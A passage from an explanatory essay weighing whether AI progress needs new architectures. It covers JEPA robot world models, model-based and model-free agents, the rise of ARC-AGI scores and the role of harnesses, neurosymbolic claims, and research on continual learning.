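After watching the internet video, V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of actions from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no rewards or task labels. Researchers then ran it on arms in two laboratories without further training. They showed it a picture of the desired result, and it searched for movements whose predicted outcome matched the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports these average success rates:

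| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached an empty point in space every time. Octo, an older policy trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded at pick-and-place about 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. V-JEPA 2's results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data. However, for pick-and-place the researchers supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. People had therefore already broken the task into steps, which is the job LeCun assigns to the configurator. The numbers are also noisy. Oddly, the arm did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one.

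The main rival approach takes a network trained on images and text from the web and teaches it to output movements. The resulting vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction like "put the cup in the sink" and directly produces commands for the arm, with no separate part that predicts what will happen. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, 160 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. With this additional data, π0 could fold laundry, which is much harder than moving a cup. Its 2025 successor, π0.5, learned to tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms from many sources of data, including about 400 hours from mobile robots.

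Several groups have since compared their own predictive systems with π0.5. *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans toward a goal picture as V-JEPA 2 does. Every size of the model succeeded at least sometimes on each of three real tasks, and larger models generally did better. π0.5 succeeded at pick-and-place 53% of the time but never at lifting an object. Two other systems beat it more clearly:

| Test | System trained to predict | π0.5 |
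|---|---|---|
| X-World, six real tasks | 81.7% | 45.0% |
| World Dreamer v5-lite, four real tasks | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| World Dreamer v5-lite, three RoboFactory tasks | 74.0% | 50.3% |

These results are decent evidence that learning to predict helps a robot, but the new system's developers ran each comparison, and π0.5 was already more than a year old. *X-World* (2026) used 20 trials per task and notes that its totals can't show how much results would vary between training runs.

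X-World and *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) are weak evidence for LeCun's design. X-World builds on what a video model has learned, which is the approach he advises against. *World Dreamer v5-lite* starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and then learns to predict and act. World Dreamer is also far from general competence. On a set of household tasks, its success rate fell from 80.8% on single-step tasks like those in training to 30.6% on unfamiliar tasks with several steps.

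Adding JEPA to a vision-language-action model has had mixed results. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) found that π0.5 followed instructions better and reached for the right object more often, but its movements frequently exceeded the arm's safety limits. The version with JEPA rarely exceeded them but tended to grasp the wrong object. Language training seems to help a robot identify what is wanted, and prediction seems to help it move, so a general robot would need both.

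### Agents that learn a model and agents that do not

Video games allow cleaner comparisons because many agents have played the same ones. DeepMind's MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2019, is the best-known agent with an explicit learned model. It isn't given the rules. One network turns the screen into a summary, a second predicts how each action would change the summary, and a third estimates the reward and the best next moves. Like JEPA, MuZero never predicts pixels. It uses these networks to search through simulated moves, as AlphaZero does.

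MuZero, which plans with a learned model, had a median score of 2,041% across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. R2D2, a model-free agent, had a median of 1,921% but used almost twice as many frames, so the model helped, but not by much. MuZero scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. In 2020 another model-free agent, Agent57, became the first to beat the human tester at all 57 games, largely because it explored better, though it needed far more play.

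Supporters of world models care more about learning from little experience, since an agent can practise in its imagination without gathering more. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides tested this in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). Many model-free agents record their experience and train on it repeatedly, which is called experience replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out that this record is already a kind of model, because it contains exactly what followed each action the agent tried in each situation. A learned model can also make predictions about new situations, but they may be wrong.

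One experiment compared SimPLe with Rainbow, an ordinary model-free agent, modified to replay its memories more often. SimPLe learned to predict the screen of each Atari game and practised for millions of steps inside its own predictions. Each agent got 100,000 real steps per game, or about two hours of play. Other researchers have since used the same test, and the scores below are percentages of the human tester's score.

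| Agent | Acts or practises with a learned model | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | yes | 44% | 14% |
| Rainbow with more replay (2019) | no | 29% | 16% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | no | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | yes | 243% | 129% |

In 2019 replay did about as well as the learned model, with a better median score but a worse average. EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, then did far better than either. Two years later BBF, a larger model-free network, roughly caught up, and the second version of EfficientZero then regained the lead. At each stage, the gap between agents with and without a learned model is small compared with the progress both have made.

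BBF's training includes an extra task, predicting its own internal summary several steps ahead, which is close to JEPA's training goal. BBF never uses these predictions to plan or to generate practice experience, and they only improve the summary it uses to choose actions. Much of the benefit of a world model may therefore come from learning to predict, whether or not the agent has a separate simulator.

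Unlike MuZero, the Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train inside short episodes generated by their world model, then act in the real game without planning ahead. The third version learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps, without any human examples. None of the model-free agents in the same comparison found one. But in 2022 OpenAI had already trained a model-free agent to make diamond tools, by having it imitate 70,000 hours of human play from the internet and then practise. A good world model replaced a vast number of human examples, but this doesn't prove that the task requires one.

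Real robots show a similar pattern. In 2022, a four-legged robot using Dreamer learned to roll off its back, stand and walk in about an hour. The same year, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught the same type of robot to walk in 20 minutes with a carefully tuned model-free method. The tasks differed, since Dreamer's robot also had to learn to get up, but the second result shows that a robot can learn to walk quickly without an explicit model.

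The two kinds of agent are also getting harder to distinguish. Zhu treats choosing an action and predicting its result as versions of one prediction task that differ only in what the network is given and what it must predict. Some recent robot systems learn both together, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) includes a version of π0.5 with a JEPA objective added to its training. If such systems keep improving, LeCun will have been right that machines should learn to predict the consequences of their actions in an abstract form, but a separate module will be one of several ways to teach them this.

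## Did puzzles designed to resist language models need a new architecture?

LeCun thinks language models lack the right kind of world model, while François Chollet thinks they lack a way to search for programs. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to defeat any system that relies on memorised patterns, however many it has stored. People find the puzzles easy. By November 2026 the best language models could solve nearly all of them and nearly all of those in two harder sequels. The puzzles are therefore a rare test of whether a supposedly missing ability required a new architecture.

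### A sample puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The invented puzzle below has the same format, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

2 . 3      . . .     4 . 2      4 . .     2 . 6 .
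. . .  ->  . . .     5 . .  ->  5 . .     . . . 3  ->  ?
. . .      2 . 3     . . .      . . 2     . . 5 .

. . . .
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom, except colour 5, which stays in place and holds up anything that lands on it. In the answer, the 2 and the 3 are in the bottom row and the 6 rests on top of the 5.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. The rules rely only on ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects, simple shapes and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and an average puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of the small turn-based games on which the choice of harness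 changed GPT-6 Astra's score so much.

### Chollet's argument for program search

A short program can solve the sample puzzle by going through each column from the bottom up and moving every coloured cell other than a 5 down until something blocks it. In Chollet's view, anyone who solves the puzzle has assembled something like this program on the spot. A base language model, which answers immediately and has only learned to predict text, can't do that. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), such models can only memorise patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, so they fail even an elementary puzzle if its rule is new. A larger model stores more patterns but still can't build a new program.

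Plain search can build new programs, but it quickly runs out of time. With 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 100 million programs of four steps and 10¹⁶ of eight. The winning entry in the first public ARC competition, in 2020, searched combinations of hand-written operations this way and solved about 20% of the puzzles.

Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search toward promising programs, much as Leela's network picks out chess moves worth examining. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he wants systems to develop solutions the way programmers do, adding useful pieces to a library as they solve more problems, and that his company Ndea is trying to build such a system. "Fall until something blocks it" would be a good candidate for the library, because it could help solve many puzzles.

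On this view, designers have to build program search. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

### How the scores rose

For five years the results fitted Chollet's argument. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In the 2024 competition, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

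In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the lower-compute run used six samples and the higher-compute run 1,024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and had also trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do.

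The later scores below come mostly from ARC Prize's results list. Chollet and colleagues give the 3% score in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5% | – | – | – |
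| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Written reasoning lets a transformer do computations that it can't do in one pass, and the newer models write a lot of it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000. Checking and revising answers helped too. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31% to 54% when a harness built by the company Poetiq had it refine its answers repeatedly. The cost per puzzle also rose, from $0.81 to $31.

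Practice may explain part of the rise. A company can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC tests' numbering of the colours, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the name of the test. A model with that much practice might need to work out very little when given a new puzzle.

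### Two small networks that seemed to point to a new design

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. Its brain-inspired design has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which was high for such a small network, and attributed the result to the hierarchy.

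ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. When the testers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computing, which may explain part of that gap.

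The refinement loop mattered much more. HRM drafts an answer, feeds the draft back into the network and revises it until a learned signal stops the process. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both got only one pass at test time.

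HRM also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize left out the 560 other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. At test time the network received a grid and the puzzle's identification number, but not the examples. It therefore had to learn during training which rule went with each number, and it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

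The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, dropped the hierarchy altogether. It is a single network of 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released version and measured what each part contributed:

| Condition | ARC-AGI-1 score |
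|---|---|
| Majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle | 40.0% |
| One attempt at the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| Majority vote, but with a blank or wrong puzzle number | 0% |
| Majority vote, stopping after the first of four recursion steps | 38.25% |

So this version does little useful recursion at test time, though recursion may have helped it learn, as refinement did for HRM. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only this version, which uses four recursion steps, while the strongest version uses six.

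An even smaller system, CompressARC, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. With 76,000 parameters, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. That supports Chollet's claim that a solver has to adapt to each new puzzle. But CompressARC adapts by gradually adjusting its weights in the ordinary way and never searches through alternative programs. Chollet and colleagues describe methods like this as program synthesis carried out in the weights, a much looser use of the term than for a search that designers build in.

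### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on efficiency, so if a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns about 6.7%. Models that averaged 0.5% or less in March 2026 had therefore made very little progress.

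The official harness was partly responsible for the low scores. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

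GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. With the adapted harness and its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two runs used different harnesses. With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With the adapted one, an OpenAI employee estimated in *GPT-6 Astra*, a discussion started by kibae, that the rise was from perhaps 30% to 99.9%. Either way, the improvement took less than two months.

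A harness can also contain the solution, and then the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings available to every customer fair, but not anything made for the benchmark. OpenAI's settings meet this standard. They improve the model's memory but give it no advice about the games. A player of these games needs to remember what it has worked out, but software outside the network can provide that memory.

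The model used this memory in a way that looks a lot like what Chollet had asked for. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, written in a shorthand it invented as it went along. In one game it wrote "14+=(59,11)" to record which cell to click to lengthen a particular mechanism, and wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

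Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for human testers.

OpenAI didn't have to supply the shorthand, just as nobody put the abstract variables into Llama. Astra also was not given a place to run code in the 99.9% run, though outsiders can't see what a company does behind its interface. On the evidence available, a trained network with a good memory was enough to solve these puzzles.

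Astra's network may not be quite an ordinary transformer. The Information reported that it is a looped transformer, which runs through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI's researchers answered that they had limited the use of this design, according to Fortune (2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks looping is likely but credits most of Astra's success to better training and data. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was also OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these factors contributed, but looping would be a modest change to the transformer, quite unlike a built-in program search.

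### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus sees the same history as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning needed other techniques to reach general AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) still argues that scaling alone is not enough, and says that large models persistently struggle with reliable symbolic reasoning.

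Marcus's main recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When its source code leaked, he found a 3,167-line section full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts any model that runs code as neurosymbolic, because classical software runs the code. He had made a similar argument about earlier reasoning models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In May 2026, he called the use of harnesses and symbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

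Marcus is right that companies added these tools and that they help. The leaked code is poor evidence for the rest of his claim, because counting the rules in a harness doesn't show how much they improve the results. Testing that would require running the same model with and without them. His definition is also very broad. If a language model with access to Python is a hybrid, then a transformer plus widely available software meets the requirement without any change to the network.

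A narrower claim about energy use looks more promising. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a planning study in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than the system it was compared with. He concedes that the hybrid was built for that one purpose. He also regards hybrids as only a starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come.

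### What each side predicted

In hindsight, either side can cite o3 as support. Chollet and colleagues say that a chain of thought can be interpreted as a program in natural language, which makes o3 a kind of program search. A supporter of transformers can answer that o3 is a transformer writing text. The predictions people made beforehand are a better guide.

Anyone who predicted in 2020 that larger base models would solve these puzzles was wrong, at least at the sizes companies have tried. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Someone who said "transformers suffice" deserves credit only if they predicted before late 2024 that transformers would succeed once they had learned to reason at length. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, that prediction would have been right.

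Chollet correctly predicted that more pretraining alone would fail and that a solver would have to adapt to each problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still specified that "large-scale pretraining" had plateaued. But his case for program search as an architectural requirement would have been supported only if language models without a built-in search had kept failing. OpenAI produced o3 in the same year that he accused the company of setting the field back.

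In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues also wrote that AI reasoning was tied to what a model already knew, and worked reliably only in fields that its training covered well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 avoid language and outside knowledge, so Astra's score of nearly 100% counts against this claim, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. The benchmark's designers chose hidden games that differ from the public ones to make such training less useful, but they can't inspect the training data.

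Marcus would have earned the most credit by naming a task that networks could not do without symbolic tools. The Olympiad proofs of 2025 and the games of 2026 would have been reasonable choices, but general language models wrote the proofs without a proof checker and apparently played the games without running code. His weaker prediction, that useful products would combine networks with ordinary software, was correct.

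Chollet has at least made forecasts that could be proved wrong. Before the scores rose, he said that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, as Semafor reported. In February 2026 he expected models to master the games in "about one year", and faster if companies targeted them, according to a reply to intenex on Hacker News. Models took about six months from the launch. He then said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated and that its speed would surprise a lot of people, in a comment quoted by a reader of kibae's discussion. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

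## Is learning after deployment the missing part?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played them, but its network did not change. What it learned was kept only in the text that the harness carried forward. People, by contrast, keep getting better at a job for months or years. Some researchers think this continual learning is the main thing today's systems lack, and that adding it will require a new kind of learner.

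### Weights, context and notes

Training to predict text and the reinforcement learning that follows both adjust a language model's weights. The company that built the model then usually freezes the weights and serves the same model to every customer until it releases the next one.

A frozen model can still pick things up. If a user tells an accounting assistant that one client wants invoices in euros, the system could keep that fact in any of these places:

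| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text a model can use at once) | The network's temporary activity | Until the conversation ends | It fills up |
| Notes | A file in the harness | Until someone deletes it | The model has to write the right thing, find it again and understand it |
| Weights | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it | New training can damage old abilities |

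*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model that relies on its context window to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. A longer window only postpones the problem. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second fills a window of a million tokens in under three hours. To retain months of work, it has to condense the work into notes or store it in its weights.

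Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, which includes tasks such as retelling a story, or remembering a user's preference and applying it later without a reminder. GPT-4 also scored zero, although the overall score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists a zero for every type of memory storage in the test. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system without lasting memory can be generally intelligent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of averaging them would give such a system a total of zero.

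Reynolds also describes long contexts and retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". That seems too harsh, since people rely on diaries and files too. But someone who could rely only on a diary would be badly handicapped, and we can't tell from the scores whether longer contexts or better retrieval would be enough.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

Suppose a tiny network predicts the bill in a café by adding one weight for coffee and another for cake. It learns that coffee with cake costs 6 and sets each weight to 3. It then trains on a new fact, that coffee alone costs 4. This raises the coffee weight to 4 but leaves the cake weight at 3, because the new example involved no cake. The network now prices coffee correctly but predicts 7 for coffee with cake. Weights of 4 and 2 would fit both facts, and the network would have found them if it had trained on both together.

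A neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a network that learned to add one to small numbers and lost that skill almost immediately when it learned to add two.

Large language models still lose old knowledge when they learn new facts, but a change of architecture can greatly reduce the loss. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% when they trained only a small add-on. They also tried a design with a large table of memory slots, updating only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned the new facts equally well, but its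 general-knowledge score fell by only 11%.

Designers can also train the network on old examples alongside new ones. This doesn't require changing the architecture, but it does require keeping the old data, which factories often can't do. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data for the company to store it all and keep retraining. The methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Predicting maintenance is a narrow task, but the problem is the same one the café network had.

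Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In a 2024 study, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layer.

### Sutton's case for a different learner

In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel why he considers language models a dead end. He argued that a model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world, so nothing makes one reply better than another and the model can't check what it has learned. It also doesn't learn from unexpected events, because its weights stay the same whatever the user does next.

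Patel objected that a model trained to solve Olympiad problems does have a goal, which is to solve them. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions in the physical world. The distinction is fair, but it leaves out a lot of current training. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for writing programs that work, and a program can fail in ways its author did not foresee.

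His better argument is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what the company's clients like and how the company works. Javed gives a more extreme example in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. People who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by looking at their feet.

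Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set out a programme based on this view. They expect agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and from measured results instead of human ratings. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep for months and treat a lower resting heart rate as a reward. They cite AlphaProof as an example of this approach. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

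The essay makes a weaker case for a new architecture than Sutton's interviews do. Silver and Sutton write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. They also define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include a model that adapts within its context window. By that definition, a frozen model that changes its plan after an error message is learning from experience, though it may not retain what it learned.

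Both men have since founded companies. Fortune (2026) lists Silver's Ineffable Intelligence with several other new laboratories, including Core Automation and Adaption Labs. At Adaption Labs, Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, wants systems that adapt efficiently to each task. Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

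### The OaK architecture

Oak Lab takes its name from Sutton's proposed design, OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes a cycle of five steps, which Sutton illustrates with a baby playing with toys:

1. The agent constructs a feature, such as a particular rattling sound.
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur again.
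3. It learns an option that does so, such as grasping the toy and shaking it.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model, treating the whole option as a single step.

New features can build on old ones, so the agent's ideas can become more abstract for as long as it runs. Designers would build in the cycle but not the ideas. This design follows the bitter lesson closely. Sutton thinks the core could fit in about five pages of code.

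The cycle depends on a network that can keep learning safely. Sutton says forgetting is curable, and his remedy has two parts. The first gives every weight its own step size, which limits how far one example can move it, and the system learns these step sizes as it goes. In the café network, a tiny step size for the coffee weight would protect the old price but also stop the network from learning the new one. The second part addresses this by continually adding units with random weights and letting training determine which are useful. A unit that switched on only when somebody bought coffee without cake could supply the missing 1 without changing the old price.

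At MIT in May 2026, Sutton acknowledged that reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet and said this was the main reason he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). OaK is therefore a research plan, and nobody can compare it with a language model. Javed also told Sequoia Capital that the new algorithms could work for language models if the models were trained with them from the start. If so, the missing part is a training method, and the transformer architecture might not have to change.

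### Can imitation produce a learner?

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a system trained to imitate can't become a true continual learner. Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout from scratch, improving over a million rounds, while a second network watches the whole process and learns to predict the program's moves. To copy the program's learning as well as its play, the second network would have to reproduce, with its own weights frozen, the effects of a huge number of weight changes in the program.

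Commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself, so it doesn't have to do everything in one pass. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment. Suppose a model is trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The concepts in those books build on each other, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. Byrnes predicts that the model would never get far enough to answer hard new questions. A student would change as she read, but the model would write every token with the same weights, so the textbooks and its own notes would remain gibberish to it.

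In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any practical computation, including a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant, and he is clearly right about literal simulation. A single update to a network with a billion weights means changing a billion numbers, and writing one token for each would take about 116 days at 100 tokens a second. The model would instead have to learn by writing explanations that later passes can use. One commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this, for example by rewarding analogies that suit its own early layers. The commenter conceded that current models were bad at it and that the training might be very inefficient.

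Byrnes also proposed a good test of the imitation claim, which is to show an imitator only the early part of another agent's training, before that agent has found its best strategy, and see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything it has seen. A commenter cited a graph that seemed to show this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably seen later, better play. Another system, OmniRL, trains on computer-generated tasks and adapts to quite different ones without changing its weights, though it does no better than decent agents trained for each task.

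Astra invented a notation for the unfamiliar rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and used it successfully, which counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's view. But each game needs only a few new ideas, while a branch of mathematics needs hundreds that build on one another. Byrnes noted that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. The 13-billion-parameter model that Levine and colleagues trained on pre-1931 text would suit a version of it, because they could give the model a textbook on a subject invented later. A negative result from such a small model would prove little, though.

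Leading models don't learn only by imitation either, because companies also train them by reinforcement learning. Byrnes leaves open how much of their ability comes from imitation, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

### Networks that change as they read

Several recent designs blur the line between context and weights. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, contains a small memory network, *M*, whose weights change as it reads. At each token, the memory adjusts itself so that the token's key *k* will retrieve its value *v*. Leaving out a term that carries earlier changes forward, the update is:

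*M*(*t*) = (1 − *α*)·*M*(*t*−1) − *θ*·∇‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The last term is the gradient of the memory's error, so a surprising token changes the memory more than a predictable one. The factor *α* makes old content fade. The researchers trained versions with up to 760 million parameters and reported that these versions could use texts of more than two million tokens. A version trained to answer questions about facts scattered through long texts did better at this than GPT-4, which had no such training.

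The same group's *Nested Learning* (2025) adds memories that update at different speeds, some at nearly every token and others rarely, so that the slower ones can preserve information the faster ones overwrite. Its network, Hope, did somewhat better than Titans and a standard transformer on common language benchmarks, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Those benchmarks mostly measure what a network learned before deployment, so the results are weak evidence about learning after deployment.

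*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gets a similar effect from an ordinary transformer whose attention covers only a limited window. The model keeps training some of its weights to predict the next token while it reads, and its earlier training prepares it to benefit from this. With 3 billion parameters, it gained as much from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention did, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did not. It was also 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, since it had compressed the text into its weights. The researchers treated long context as a problem of continual learning rather than architecture, and their results are good evidence that a transformer can learn usefully while it reads.

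In all these experiments, the system learns from a single text and normally discards what it learned afterwards. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, comes closer to lasting memory. It trains a second network to turn a document into a small set of weight changes for a language model, without a long training run. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because storing a document's contents differs from building up new understanding. Researchers are also trying continual learning in world models. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes Wang's work with LeCun on a model that can respond during planning to surprises, such as an object being lighter than expected.

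### Improvement on the job

The autocomplete model in the programming tool Cursor is the clearest commercial example of a model whose weights change after deployment. It suggests edits, programmers accept or ignore them, and Cursor uses their reactions as rewards to update the network. In September 2025 the company reported that a new model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The model was learning from the consequences of its own actions, which is what Sutton asks for.

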